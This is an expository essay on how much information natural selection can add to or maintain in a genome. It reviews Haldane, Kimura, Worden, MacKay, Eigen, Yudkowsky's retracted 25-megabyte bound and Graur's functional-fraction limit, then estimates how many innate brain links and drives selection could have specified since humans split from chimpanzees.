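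Haldane's sum gives a stricter limit because he compared the population with an ideal individual who has every favored variant. Suppose that 1,000 variants are spreading at once, each carried by half the population, and that each multiplies fitness by 1.01. The ideal individual would be about 140 times as fit as the average one. No human couple could have 140 times the usual number of children, so by Haldane's reasoning the variants could not all spread at once. But the chance that anyone has all 1,000 is one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. If recombination shuffles the variants independently, the fittest of 10,000 people is only about 1.8 times as fit as the average, and all 1,000 variants go on spreading. Without recombination, favored variants in different individuals never come together, and the lineages that carry them have to displace one another.

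Geneticists found other reasons the cost of selection could be lower. Kimura and Crow, in *Natural selection and gene substitution*, report the mathematician William Feller's objection that Haldane neglected changes in population size. Frozen Evolution's *Haldane’s dilemma applies only to hard selection* points out that his dilemma assumes selection that kills the unfit regardless of who they compete with. If a forest has room for 1,000 birds and 3,000 hatch, 2,000 will die anyway, and selection only affects which ones.

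Kimura eventually put population size into the limit as well. Kimura (1995), in *Limitations of Darwinian Selection in a Finite Population*, gives the number of sites that can evolve at the same time as less than

−(Nₑ/2) ln(1 − L)

Nₑ is the effective population size, roughly the number of breeding individuals that would produce the same random fluctuation in gene frequencies as the real population. If Nₑ is 10,000, a common estimate for human ancestors, and the load is 10 percent, about 530 sites can evolve at once.

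### Does the one-bit limit survive?

Worden rejects MacKay's result, arguing that MacKay never properly defined the information he was counting and that fitness in real organisms isn't a sum of independent contributions.

The complaint about counting is partly fair. Having 4,000 more good bits out of 100 million than coin-flipping would give is so slight a departure from chance that, measured as improbability, it amounts to less than half a bit. But this measure grows with the square of the departure. After 100 generations the average genome has gained more than 300,000 good bits, which amounts to about 2,800 bits of improbability. Worden's limit would allow 100, or one bit per generation, for a population in which half the young survive.

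The second complaint is more serious. A protein works because of how it folds, and folding is nothing like a sum of the effects of individual DNA letters. A chain of chemical reactions fails if any enzyme in it fails, so Worden argues that the contributions of genes at least multiply rather than add. In an eye or a brain, one wrong detail may make all the others useless.

Multiplying fitness effects instead of adding them would not by itself change the outcome in MacKay's model, because the less fit half dies and so only the ranking of individuals matters. If each good bit multiplied fitness by 1.01, the same individuals would die.

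*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) shows in a simulation that the advantage also holds under gentler selection. Each of 40 individuals had a genome of 1,000 sites, every good variant multiplied fitness by 1.01, and the parents' genomes mixed freely. Starting from random genomes, the population accumulated 88 bits. The researchers measured those bits in the trait under selection, so Worden's objection that MacKay counted only DNA doesn't apply. By their measure, the cost of selection averaged 0.0012 bits per generation once the population had settled. Over the 5,000 generations before they measured the information, that adds up to 6 bits, or a little more because fitness varied most at the start. If each bit of information required a full bit of cost, the population could not have reached 88.

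Worden is right about the remaining cases, where a missing part ruins the whole. In the NK model, which Peck and Waxman used for their argument about frozen letters, a lineage soon gets stuck if every site interacts with every other. Sex would not help to assemble a working protein from random letters. But selection on living people starts with proteins that already fold. Most traits that geneticists have studied in people vary because of many variants with small effects, and adding or multiplying those effects is a reasonable approximation.

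Worden also gives the example of a fish that evolves a new sense organ, which needs 40 bits of design and makes the fish 20 percent fitter. The organ evolves in ten stages of four bits, each adding 2 percent to fitness. At the start of a stage, one fish in 16 has the right combination by chance, and it takes about 130 generations for half the population to have it. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, which is 0.03 bits per generation, and Worden can see no way for sex to speed up the spread of a variant that is already there. He may well be right about that one organ. But recombination allows hundreds of unrelated traits to improve in the same 1,300 generations, and Worden set out to find a limit on the total rate.

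He gives only a sentence or two to his best point against MacKay, which is that good variants have to arise before they can spread. MacKay's model starts with each version of every bit in half the population, while two copies of the human genome differ at only about one letter in 1,000. With the human level of variation, 10⁸ positions would give a standard deviation in fitness of about 220 good bits instead of 5,000, and the first generation would gain fewer than 200. After that, the supply of good variants would depend on new mutations.

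### A general bound

Hledík and colleagues prove a limit that covers both the slow results and the fast ones. They define information by comparing evolution with and without selection. Imagine running the same stretch of history many times, and let ψ be the probability of each outcome with selection and φ its probability without. The information is

D = Σ ψ log₂(ψ/φ)

If selection always produces the same DNA letters at 100 positions, and those positions would be random without selection, D is 200 bits. D can be calculated for the state of the whole population, the DNA of one individual or a trait. It is at least as large for the population as for the DNA, and at least as large for the DNA as for the trait, so an upper limit on D for the population also applies to the other two.

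The cost of selection is

C = Σ x w log₂ w

where x is the share of the population with a given genotype and w is that genotype's fitness relative to the average. If everyone has the same fitness, C is zero. If half the population reproduces equally and the other half not at all, w is 2 for the half that does, and C is one bit. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. To produce the next generation of N individuals, nature draws kN parents. k is 1 in an asexual population, and 2 in a sexual one where selection affects both parents.
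2. Without selection, the chance of drawing a genotype is x. With selection it is xw. Measured in the same way as D, the difference between these two sets of chances is exactly C bits per draw.
3. The draws are independent, so selection exerts kNC bits of control over the whole generation.
4. Part of that control affects only the route the population takes, and leaves no trace in where it ends up. The information gained can't exceed the control exerted, so on average

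gain in D per generation ≤ kN × C

The older limits are C itself. When two of every n offspring survive and reproduce equally, w is n/2 for the survivors, and C = log₂(n/2), which is Worden's formula. When the load L is small, C is at most about L/ln 2, which is Kimura's. The new limit is kN times higher, where kN is the number of draws. MacKay's fast rate is below this limit. With N = 10,000, k = 2 and C = 1, the limit is 20,000 bits per generation, and his model gains 3,000 or 4,000.

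The strength of selection determines how close a population can get to the ceiling. If a single new mutation arises in an asexual population of 10,000 and only its carrier may reproduce, everybody in the next generation has the mutation. Without selection, the mutation would have had a one in 10,000 chance of eventually spreading to everybody through a long random walk, so selection has gained 13.3 bits. The cost C is also 13.3 bits. The population therefore gains one bit per unit of cost, in line with the old limits, although the bound would allow 10,000. Selection this strong is inefficient because it forces all 10,000 draws to go the same way at once, when it hardly matters for the result whether the mutation spreads in one generation or in thousands.

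Under weak selection, a variant's frequency changes mostly by chance, and selection slightly shifts the odds of where it ends up. When fitness differences are small, the cost of selection, C, is proportional to the variance in fitness, so halving a variant's advantage cuts C to a quarter. The information gained also shrinks, but under strong selection C grows much faster than the gain. In the limit of very weak selection, an asexual population can gain up to N bits per unit of C. A single site under such weak selection holds little information, 0.088 bits in the simulation with 1,000 sites. A large total therefore requires many sites, and recombination must let them evolve more or less independently.

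### A tenth of the genome in a million generations

To show how much the bound allows, Hledík and colleagues take N = 10,000, k = 2 and a cost of 0.03. The ceiling is then

2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation

In a million generations that makes 600 million bits, or 75 megabytes, a tenth of what the genome can store and more than Rands and colleagues' estimate of what selection now protects. The cost is modest. By the paper's conversion for weak selection, 0.03 corresponds to a variance in relative fitness of about 0.04, or a standard deviation of 20 percent. (The paper gives the variance as 0.018, which is too low by its own formula.)

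They don't believe this happened. Some selection was surely strong, and when selection is strong, most of it adds no information. Selection also changes direction. If a cold spell favors one set of variants and a warm spell the other, the second reverses the effect of the first, though both require the full amount of selection. Sites close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, which also makes selection less efficient. And the 0.03 has to come on top of the selection needed to maintain the information the species already has.

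Their results suggest that the supply of mutations is a further obstacle. When they simulated a single site with ongoing mutation, information built up over about 1/μ generations, where μ is the mutation rate per site. In mammals μ is roughly one in 100 million, so this would take about 100 million generations, a hundred times longer than the example allows. In a population with 10,000 copies of the genome, a given position would mutate about 100 times in a million generations, and about a third of those mutations would produce the favored letter. Under very weak selection, each of these would have only slightly more than the one-in-10,000 chance of taking over that it would have by luck, so only about one position in 300 would change. Changing most positions in the time available would require strong selection, and the information gained would then be far below the ceiling of 600 bits.

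The rate at which letters change gives a more realistic figure for the human lineage. Fruit of Preterition explains that mutations that don't affect fitness replace the old letter at a rate equal to the mutation rate, whatever the population size. For 3.1 billion positions, that is about 31 letters per generation, and this rate roughly predicts the number of differences between humans and chimpanzees. Even if selection had chosen every one of those letters, it would have added only about 62 bits per generation, at two bits per letter, leaving aside positions where the right letter was already there. Over 250,000 generations, that comes to just under 2 megabytes. The true amount must be much smaller, because most of the replacements were probably neutral, but it could still be several times the 31 kilobytes that a limit of one bit per generation allows.

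## How much information can selection keep against mutation?

Every child has between 70 and 150 mutations that neither parent carried, according to estimates in *The Case for Junk DNA*. Most have no important effect, but a few damage DNA that the organism needs. If selection didn't remove the damaged copies, they would accumulate until the information was gone. The more information a genome holds, the more errors selection has to remove in each generation. This suggests a limit on how much information a species can keep, however long selection has had to build it up. The best-known figure for that limit, 25 megabytes, is well below the estimates based on conserved DNA, and its author withdrew it within days after a simulation showed that recombination makes selection far better at removing errors than he had assumed.

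### One mutation, one death

Take a position in the DNA where the organism needs one particular letter. Copying errors replace that letter at a rate of μ per generation, and individuals with the wrong letter leave a fraction s fewer offspring. Let q be the share of the population with the wrong letter. In each generation mutation raises q by about μ and selection lowers it by about sq, so q stops changing when

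q = μ/s

Geneticists call this state mutation-selection balance. The deaths it requires, as a share of the population, are sq, which equals μ. The harmfulness of the mutation, s, has dropped out. A mutation that kills every carrier causes one death and disappears. A mutation that kills one carrier in 10,000 will on average pass through 10,000 people before it disappears, and it also causes one death. (Failing to reproduce counts as a death here.)

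This is the rule of "one mutation, one death". According to a summary of the debate on LessWrong, an online discussion forum, it means that if glasses make nearsightedness less dangerous, more people will become nearsighted until the total danger is back where it was. For counting bits, the rule implies that protecting any position takes the same number of deaths per generation, whether the letter there slightly adjusts the fear of heights or is essential for the heart to form.

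The chemist Manfred Eigen derived a limit on genome length from similar considerations. He was interested in the origin of life, when copying must have been very inaccurate. Watkins, in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, gives a short version of the derivation. If a genome has L positions, the chance of copying it without any error is about e^(−μL). Suppose that half of the offspring survive and that the organism reproduces without sex. Selection can then keep the whole population at the best sequence only if more than half of the copies are perfect, which requires

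L < ln 2/μ

Beyond a certain length, a genome collects errors faster than selection can remove them, which Eigen called an error catastrophe. In mammals the mutation rate μ is roughly one in 100 million, so the limit would be about 70 million positions. Having more offspring doesn't raise the limit much, because it grows only with the logarithm of their number. If only one in 16 offspring survived, the limit would still be under 280 million positions.

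### The 25-megabyte calculation

In 2007, Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* applied this reasoning to mammals, using the following steps:

1. Selection in mammals amounts to about one bit per generation, which is Worden's limit for couples with four offspring.
2. Copying errors occur at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per base per generation.
3. A genome with 10⁸ meaningful bases therefore acquires about one harmful mutation each time it is copied.
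4. By the rule of one mutation, one death, removing those mutations uses up all the available selection. More than 10⁸ meaningful bases would be more than selection could maintain.
5. At two bits per base, 10⁸ bases hold 200 million bits, or 25 megabytes.

Yudkowsky thought that mammals' ancestors had reached this limit hundreds of millions of years ago, and that evolution had since been trading old complexity for new. In the discussion below the essay, he also applied the limit to the mind. The brain becomes more complex as it takes in information from its environment, but its core learning algorithms would have to fit into 25 megabytes.

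Yudkowsky then tested the argument with a simulation in which each pair of parents had four children, recombination was random, and the better half of the children survived. With a mutation rate of 0.1 per bit, the population maintained 20 good bits, although his argument allowed only 10. Wei Dai, one of the commenters, rewrote the program to run faster and tried a range of mutation rates (μ) on a population of 1,000 with genomes of 1,000 bits. The number of good bits grew in proportion to 1/μ², not 1/μ. At a mutation rate of 0.005, the population kept 947 good bits, compared with the 200 that Yudkowsky's reasoning allows.

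Another commenter switched off recombination. The population then kept 6 bits at a mutation rate μ of 0.1, 12 or 13 at 0.05, and 27 at 0.025. These numbers are roughly proportional to 1/μ and close to Eigen's ln 2/μ. So the original reasoning was roughly right for asexual organisms but wrong for sexual ones.

Yudkowsky added a warning to the essay asking readers not to cite his calculation, though he still believed that evolution has a speed limit and a complexity limit. According to the LessWrong summary, the failure of the proof doesn't show that the genome holds more than 25 megabytes. That is correct, but there is direct evidence that it does. Rands and colleagues estimated that 253 million base pairs are under purifying selection, which is two and a half times Yudkowsky's limit. But a calculation with such round inputs could easily be off by that much, so the comparison of species would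 not have refuted it without the simulations.

### How one death removes many mutations

The "one mutation, one death" rule treats each position separately. But selection acts on whole individuals, and some carry many more harmful mutations than others. Suppose the genome has G positions that matter and the average individual carries M harmful mutations.

1. With random mating and free recombination, the mutations are spread among individuals more or less independently. The number per individual then has a standard deviation of about √M.
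2. As in MacKay's model, removing the worse half of the population shifts the average by 0.8 standard deviations, here 0.8√M.
3. Copying errors add about Gμ new mutations per individual.
4. The average stops changing when 0.8√M = Gμ, which gives

M = (Gμ/0.8)²

5. The genome stays mostly intact as long as M is well below G. This requires G to be well below 0.64/μ².

For Wei Dai's run with 1,000 bits and a mutation rate of 0.005, the formula predicts 39 bad bits and 961 good ones, close to the 947 good bits in the simulation. With a mutation rate of 10⁻⁸, the limit is over 6 million billion positions, about two million times the length of the human genome. Even if all 3.1 billion positions in the genome mattered, each copy would gain 31 new errors per generation and settle at about 1,500. The half of the population that died would carry about 60 more errors per genome than the half that survived,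 so each death would remove many at once. A footnote in MacKay's work on recombination had already contained the 1/μ² result.

Wei Dai uses an exam to explain how a single bit of selection can repair 31 errors. A student has to answer 100 true-or-false questions and knows nothing about the subject. A friend has stolen the answer key but can send only one bit. If the friend sends the answer to one question, the expected score rises from 50 to 50.5. If the friend instead reports whether "true" or "false" is the more common answer, and the student gives that answer to every question, the expected score is about 54. The second message helps more because it gives a little information about every question. Yudkowsky came to think that Worden's limit of one bit per generation might hold in a form where each bit cancels a number of mutations that grows as the square root of the number present.

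The derivation assumes very favorable conditions, in which selection ranks the population by number of mutations and removes exactly the worse half. Real selection is less exact, and real deaths are often accidents. Recombination can't help with a mutation that is fatal by itself, because the carrier dies before its genes can mix with anyone else's. A limit of roughly 1/μ therefore still applies to positions where any single error is fatal. Backup copies of a gene don't avoid the limit either. One commenter proposed that if an animal needs only one of four copies, a death would remove four broken ones. Yudkowsky replied that four copies also break four times as often, and the commenter agreed.

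### Bits that selection chose and bits that do something

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to the 25 megabytes on different grounds. His example was a program in which many bits appear at random, many others are copied from earlier bits, and the programmer may choose the value of a bit at most K times. In one sense the finished program contains at most K bits of meaningful information. But a reader of the code could find that far more than K bits, perhaps all of them, do something useful, because the chosen bits work only in combination with the random ones around them.

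Gene duplication is a real example, as Yudkowsky acknowledged in reply. A copying accident duplicates a whole gene, a few letters of the copy change, and the organism has a second working protein. Selection has chosen only those few letters, but the new protein depends on hundreds. So the limits on how fast selection can add information, such as one bit per generation, don't limit how many DNA letters a drive can depend on.

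Aaronson's *Deoxyribononapproximability* treats part of this question as a mathematical problem. A string of DNA letters starts empty and can be changed by four operations: inserting a letter, deleting a stretch, reversing a stretch, and copying a stretch to somewhere else. The problem is whether a few operations can produce a long sequence that no fast algorithm can distinguish from a random one. If they could, a few choices could look like a great deal of information to any realistic observer. They can't, because the kind of compression used in zip files estimates the number of operations to within a factor of 4 when reversals aren't allowed. Andy Drucker, a commenter, extended this result to reversals, with a factor of 16. A few rearrangements of existing DNA therefore can't make a genome look random. That takes many single-letter changes, which mutation supplies whether or not selection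 favors them.

Aaronson then noticed that he had misread the essay, which limits how many positions selection can protect from errors. A position needs protection if changing it does harm, even if its letter got there by accident. He suggested that a genome might get around this limit with an error-correcting code, which stores a message with enough redundancy that a reader can recover it when some of the symbols are wrong. If other genes could compensate for the errors in any small group of genes, a genome could reliably hold far more than 10⁸ bits. He doubted that this happens in real organisms, since a change to a single base pair can cause a terrible disease. A code that good would also suppress beneficial mutations.

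### Alice's flies

Watkins shows that a sexual population can get some of the benefit of an error-correcting code without any machinery for reading one. The demonstration starts with a thought experiment. Alice, a geneticist in prison, wants to send a message to her colleague Bob. She can only catch wild fruit flies, breed them selectively in her cell for many generations, and release the final generation on an agreed day. Bob then catches a single fly, sequences its DNA and decodes the message. The problem is to work out how much information Alice can send him this way.

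Bob may catch only one fly because evolution depends on the information needed to build a fly, which each fly has to carry itself. If he could catch hundreds, Alice could put a message into the mix of variants across the population within a single generation, but no individual fly would contain much of it. The largest message Alice can reliably send is the channel's capacity, in Shannon's sense. It measures how precisely selection can specify a fly's body and innate behavior.

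In the mathematical model, a genome is a string of L bits and Alice's message is a target string. In each generation, the half of the flies that best match the target become parents. Each bit of a child's genome comes from a randomly chosen parent, then flips with probability μ. After many generations, mutation and selection balance. There are two very different ways to use the genome.

A short genome can match the target exactly, as in Eigen's case. It then holds one bit per position, up to ln 2/μ bits. With a mutation rate of one in 1,000, that is 693 bits.

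A long genome can't match the target exactly, because too many positions are mutating. But it can match more often than chance. With a million positions and the same mutation rate, a position in the average fly agrees with Alice's target about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. This is worth only about a tenth of a bit per position, but a million positions together carry about 100,000 bits, well over a hundred times as much as the short genome. As the genome gets longer, the capacity approaches

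0.115/μ²

Without sex, selection can keep only on the order of ln(N)/μ of information against mutation, where N is the population size and μ is the mutation rate. To match a sexual population, an asexual one would need a size exponential in 1/μ, which is impossible at realistic mutation rates.

Watkins suggests that real organisms may use both kinds of code. Some parts of the genome must be exact for cells to work, and Eigen's limit applies to those. But the processes that regulate genes and build the body might respond to slight biases at a huge number of positions, in which case DNA that looks like junk could carry a lot of information. Nobody knows whether such diffuse codes tend to evolve, or whether they would last if they did. The model also assumes the kind of selection that makes these codes most effective.

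Reaching the full capacity requires a population of more than about 1/(4μ). For a mutation rate μ of 10⁻⁸, this is 25 million breeding individuals, but the effective population of human ancestors was about 10,000.

### What weak selection can maintain

Hledík and colleagues ask how many bits a population of that size can keep for each bit of C, their measure of the cost of selection.

Under strong selection, a population removes every harmful mutation soon after it appears. In a population of N, a given position mutates Nμ times per generation, and removing one mutation costs about 1/(N ln 2) bits. Keeping one bit of information at that position therefore costs μ/ln 2 per generation, which means that each unit of cost maintains

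ln 2/μ bits

This is Eigen's limit again. For μ = 10⁻⁸ it comes to 69 million bits, or 8.7 megabytes.

Under weak selection, a population maintains about N²s²/(2 ln 2) bits at a position whose preferred letter has an advantage of s, at a cost of about Nμs²/(2 ln 2). Dividing the first by the second gives N/μ bits per unit of cost. A more exact version, which also holds when mutations are common, is

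N/(μ(1 + 4Nμ))

In very large populations this approaches 1/(4μ²), which is again an inverse square of the mutation rate. For human ancestors, with N = 10,000 and μ = 10⁻⁸, the correction in the brackets hardly matters, and the result is about 10¹² bits per unit of cost. The entire genome can store 6.2 billion bits, less than a hundredth of that, so its length is a tighter limit than mutation.

Weak selection can't fill the genome to capacity, though, because it leaves each position only slightly biased. If each of the 3.1 billion positions held a tenth of a bit, the genome would hold 310 million bits, or 39 megabytes, and maintaining them would take only about 0.0003 bits per generation. Maintaining the same amount under strong selection would take about 4.5 bits per generation, which by Worden's formula would require each couple to have about 45 offspring.

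The simulation with 40 individuals and 1,000 sites supports the formula for weak selection. It maintained 71,000 bits per unit of cost, close to the formula's 74,000 and far above the roughly 1,400 expected under strong selection. The advantage shrinks when the total cost reaches about 0.1, because the fate of each variant then depends more on which other variants accompany it. Hledík and colleagues proved a general limit on accumulating information but have none for maintaining it, and they say that claims about any real genome need more work.

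Still, a position that holds a tenth of a bit changes almost as freely as one with no function, so comparisons between species would probably miss it. The estimates of 63 or 83 megabytes from conserved DNA could therefore leave out information in the DNA behind traits that depend on many variants with small effects. No one knows how much of this information there is.

### How many children would it take?

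Biologists also use the burden of harmful mutations to argue about junk DNA. If a population could tolerate only one new harmful mutation per person, then 70 to 150 new mutations per person would mean that at most about 1 percent of the genome can matter. *The Case for Junk DNA* gives this calculation but notes that people seem to sustain 2.1 to 10 harmful mutations each, which raises the limit to about 10 percent. Under the traditional model, with 2.2 new harmful mutations per person, near the low end of that range, average fitness would be e^(−2.2), or 11 percent of that of a person with none. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* explains that 89 percent of offspring would then die, and each woman would need to have about 18 children.

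Graur (2017), in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, turns this into a limit. If n positions are functional and each suffers harmful mutations at a rate of μ_d, average fitness relative to a mutation-free person is

(1 − 2μ_d)ⁿ

To keep the population constant, the average number of children per person has to be 1 divided by this quantity. Graur takes 2 children per person, or 4 per couple, as the most that human populations could sustain. For μ_d he considers a wide range. The lowest value, 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, combines the lowest estimate of the mutation rate with the assumption that only 4 percent of mutations in functional DNA do any harm. With that value, a functional fraction of 15 percent already requires 2.1 children per person, so he concludes that the fraction can't exceed 15 percent. If 80 percent of the genome were functional, as ENCODE reported, each couple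 would need to have 102 children. (The abstract of *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* on PubMed gives the limit as 25 percent, but the journal's text has 15.)

But Graur's own best estimate, based on experiments on proteins, is that about 40 percent of mutations in functional DNA are harmful, not 4 percent. With that estimate, his model would limit the functional fraction to less than 2 percent, which he agrees is clearly false. He infers that harmful mutations must be much rarer than the experiments suggest, but one could just as well infer that the model is wrong.

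Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020) argue in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* that Graur's limits are too low. They first point out that he mistakenly counts the 6.1 billion letters of both chromosome sets as separate sites, though his formula already allows for two copies of each, so his limits should be twice as high. Their main objection is that he compares the average person with someone who has no harmful mutations, and no such person has ever lived.

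Suppose that 5 percent of the genome is functional, harmful mutations arise at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per functional site, and each reduces fitness by half a percent when a person has one copy. The average person then carries about 320 of them. The chance of carrying none is e^(−320). The number varies between people with a standard deviation of about 18, so in a population of a billion the luckiest person would be about five standard deviations below the average and have 231. That person would be 1.56 times as fit as the average. In general the figure is

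e^(5√(nus))

where n is the number of functional sites, u the harmful mutation rate per site, and s the loss of fitness from two copies of a mutation. Unlike the traditional load, it depends on how harmful mutations are. The table compares the luckiest person with Graur's imaginary one, both relative to an average fitness of 1.

| Functional share of the genome | Fittest of a billion, s = 0.001 | Fittest of a billion, s = 0.01 | Person with no harmful mutations |
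|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.15 | 1.56 | 4.95 |
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.88 | 24 |
| 50% | 1.56 | 4.11 | 8.9 million |
| 100% | 1.88 | 7.39 | 79 trillion |

Haldane's argument about replacing many gene variants at once contains the same mistake. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues take no position on how much of the genome is functional, and they think many criticisms of ENCODE's 80 percent estimate are well founded. They claim only that the burden of mutations does not set a low limit on the functional share. Their calculation assumes that sites are inherited independently and that their effects on fitness multiply.

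Graur's method also can't settle how much DNA is useful for another reason. The biology blog Sandwalk (2017) points out that it doesn't count against hypotheses in which most DNA matters only for its bulk, since changing a letter would then do no harm. Sandwalk considers the evidence for those hypotheses poor. Even if they were right, such DNA, like spacers, would add almost nothing to a count of bits.

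Matheson, Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Human deleterious mutation rate slows adaptation and implies high fitness variance*, object that the reply to Graur assumes mutations are too mild. They estimate that each person has between 2 and 10 new harmful mutations, and that a single copy of one reduces fitness by 0.9 percent on average. With those values, the formula makes the fittest of a billion people between 2 and 4.5 times as fit as the average. At the top of that range, a person would have nine surviving children where the average is two, which is unusual but possible. If the whole genome were functional and mutations were this harmful everywhere, the fittest person would be about 15 times as fit as the average and have about 30 surviving children. The burden of mutations therefore makes it implausible that every letter of the genome matters a lot. But Di and colleagues found that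 most harmful mutations outside protein-coding DNA have weak effects, which add little to the burden.

Matheson and colleagues also simulated mutations too mild for selection to remove reliably. In a population of 20,000 over 200,000 generations, 56,255 harmful mutations and only 6,387 beneficial ones spread to everyone. The population did not decline, because the average beneficial mutation that spread had about a hundred times the effect of the average harmful one. For example, many proteins may get slightly worse at folding until one improvement in a helper protein makes up for all of them. An innate drive could likewise keep working for millions of years while many of the DNA letters behind it change.

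## How much of that information could specify drives?

Most estimates of how much information selection has put into the genome cover the whole organism, but Worden gives one for the brain alone. He notes that trilobites had complex eyes 540 million years ago, which would have been useless without a brain to process their signals. He allows 100 million generations since then and assumes, for illustration, that a tenth of a bit per generation went into the design of the brain. That makes 10 million bits, or **1.25 megabytes**, which he offers as a rough upper limit for any animal brain. Drives could account for only part of this, because it also covers everything else innate in the brain, including its learning rules and the circuits that control breathing. Worden also concludes that human brains contain at most a few percent more design information than those of other primates.

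### Checking the generations

If 100 million generations took 500 million years, the average generation lasted five years. That seems long for a lineage that consisted mostly of fish and small land animals. Kimura's figures for the same period imply an average of about a year and a half, or some 340 million generations. At a tenth of a bit per generation, the total would be 4.3 megabytes.

Worden gives 10,000 generations for the last two million years, when the human brain grew fastest. This must be a slip, because it would make each generation 200 years long. At 25 years per generation, there were 80,000. If the brain gained a tenth of a bit in each, it gained 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, which is less than a tenth of a percent of his total. Even at three bits per generation, it would have gained 30 kilobytes, or 2.4 percent. His "few percent" therefore still holds after the correction,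 given the rates he assumes.

The rates are the weaker part of the estimate. His limit of about one bit per generation doesn't hold for populations with recombination, so selection could have produced more than the 1.25 megabytes estimated for slow evolution. The brain's share of one tenth is a guess, because nobody has measured it.

### The budget since the split from chimpanzees

A drive that only humans have must have evolved after their ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Scientific American's *Genes Expressed in Brain Evolving at a Medium Pace* puts the split at five to eight million years ago. The midpoint, 6.5 million years, is 260,000 generations of 25 years. At Kimura's rate of 0.29 bits per generation, selection would have added 75,000 bits, or about 9 kilobytes, for the whole organism. At the 600 bits per generation in the example by Hledík and colleagues, the total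 would be 156 million bits, or about 20 megabytes.

The second figure is about 2,000 times the first, mainly because of population size. Hledík and colleagues assume only a tenth of Kimura's cost of selection, but their bound multiplies this smaller cost by 20,000. A population comes close to that bound only when selection is very weak.

The human lineage can't have gained 20 megabytes, since even if selection had picked every DNA letter that changed, it would have added only about 2 megabytes. Rands and colleagues estimate that 8.2 percent of the genome is functional. If only changes in that DNA count, and it changed as fast as the rest, selection would have added at most 165 kilobytes. The true figure is probably lower because purifying selection slows change in functional DNA, though this calculation leaves out duplicated genes and any information spread thinly over the rest of the genome.

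There is also some evidence that the brain didn't get an unusually large share of recent changes. The geneticist Chung-I Wu told Scientific American that the evolution of genes active in the human brain has slowed, contrary to some earlier reports. But a gene can stay the same while the DNA that controls it changes.

### What one innate link might cost

Byrnes gives an example of something the genome has to specify. When an animal is malnourished, its brain turns down a process that burns fuel to keep the body warm. He thinks this depends on an innate connection between two groups of neurons. One is in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that regulates hunger, thirst, temperature and hormones. The other is in the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. Hunger neurons in the hypothalamus do send fibers to this part of the brainstem, but researchers have only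 speculated about what the receiving neurons control.

Nothing in the chemistry of neurons favors a connection that makes malnourished animals save energy over a useless one, such as one that gives them goosebumps. Some part of the genome therefore has to specify the useful connection. Learning is a poor substitute, because an animal that has to starve to find out which connection saves energy may die before it can use what it learned.

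Byrnes puts the number of small, specialized cell groups in the hypothalamus and brainstem at many hundreds or a few thousand. Suppose there are 2,000. The sender can be any of them, so can the receiver, and the link can either excite or inhibit. This gives

2,000 × 2,000 × 2 = 8 million possible links

and choosing one of them takes log₂(8,000,000), or about **23 bits**. A list of 10,000 such links would take 230,000 bits, or 29 kilobytes.

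These numbers are only an illustration, but the information needed to specify a link depends little on the number of groups. It would be 18 bits with 400 groups and 28 bits with 10,000. Since the order of the links doesn't matter, a more efficient code than the list would fit all 10,000 links into about 14 kilobytes. A table showing, for each of the 4 million pairs, whether the first group excites, inhibits or has no effect on the second would take 0.8 megabytes, which is the most that any wiring diagram at this level of detail could need.

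A drive involves several links. Researchers can make an animal eat by stimulating one group of hunger neurons in the hypothalamus. A hormone from the empty stomach excites these neurons, while a hormone from fat cells and another from the gut after a meal quiet them. The neurons signal to the brainstem that the animal is undernourished, dull its pain, probably reduce its energy use, and inhibit the neurons that suppress appetite. If each of these three inputs and four outputs takes as many bits as one link, specifying this much of hunger takes about 160 bits, or 20 bytes.

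The table below uses these information requirements to estimate how many new links selection could have specified since the split from chimpanzees. It assigns a tenth of each information total to the brain, as Worden did, and assumes that all of this share specified new links.

| Assumed rate | Whole organism, 260,000 generations | New links in the brain | New drives of seven links each |
|---|---|---|---|
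| Kimura's 0.29 bits per generation | 9 kB | 330 | 47 |
| One bit per generation | 33 kB | 1,100 | 160 |
| Every letter changed in functional DNA | 165 kB | 5,700 | 820 |
| Every letter changed anywhere | 2 MB | 70,000 | 10,000 |
| 600 bits per generation (Hledík and colleagues) | 20 MB | 680,000 | 97,000 |

The figures for Kimura's rate are probably too generous. He adopted Haldane's pace of one gene variant replaced every 300 generations, which allows about 870 replacements since the split. If each new link takes at least one replacement, a tenth of the replacements would provide fewer than 90 links, or a dozen drives.

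But a single changed letter could be enough to create a link. There are about 9 billion possible one-letter changes to the human genome, so picking one takes 33 bits, more than the 23 needed to pick a link. Most one-letter changes do nothing useful, and nobody knows how many of the 8 million possible links could each be created by a one-letter change.

Worden uses similar arithmetic to argue against a sudden origin of language. Some linguists think "merge", an operation that combines words into larger phrases, appeared in a single event less than 200,000 years ago. He supposes merge needed 24 bits of new brain design. In a breeding population of 10,000, or about 2¹³, the chance that somebody has the right combination is 2¹³ × 2⁻²⁴, or about one in 2,000. He says we can safely dismiss any account that requires an event rarer than one in a billion, but one in 2,000 is far more likely than that.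 If each generation were an independent draw, the 8,000 generations in 200,000 years would produce the combination about four times. So his own assumptions allow an innate link of 23 bits to arise in one step.

### What the price leaves out

A list of links doesn't include their strengths, but giving each of the 10,000 links one of 16 strengths would add only 5 kilobytes. Specifying timing and coordination takes more information. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, use swallowing as an example. A circuit in the brainstem has to activate dozens of head muscles in the right order, and adjust to breathing and to what is in the mouth and stomach.

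Some innate reactions also need a detector. For example, the brainstem appears to contain circuitry that estimates whether something in view is slithering like a snake. If such a detector needed 1,000 connection strengths at four bits each, it would take up 500 bytes, as much as 170 links, and a hundred such detectors would take up 50 kilobytes. Worden assumes that a new behavior that helps an animal evade predators needs only 40 bits, less than two links, but he chose that number to illustrate a calculation about the speed of natural selection. His figure also leaves out the information needed to attach a drive to something the brain has to learn about first, such as friendship.

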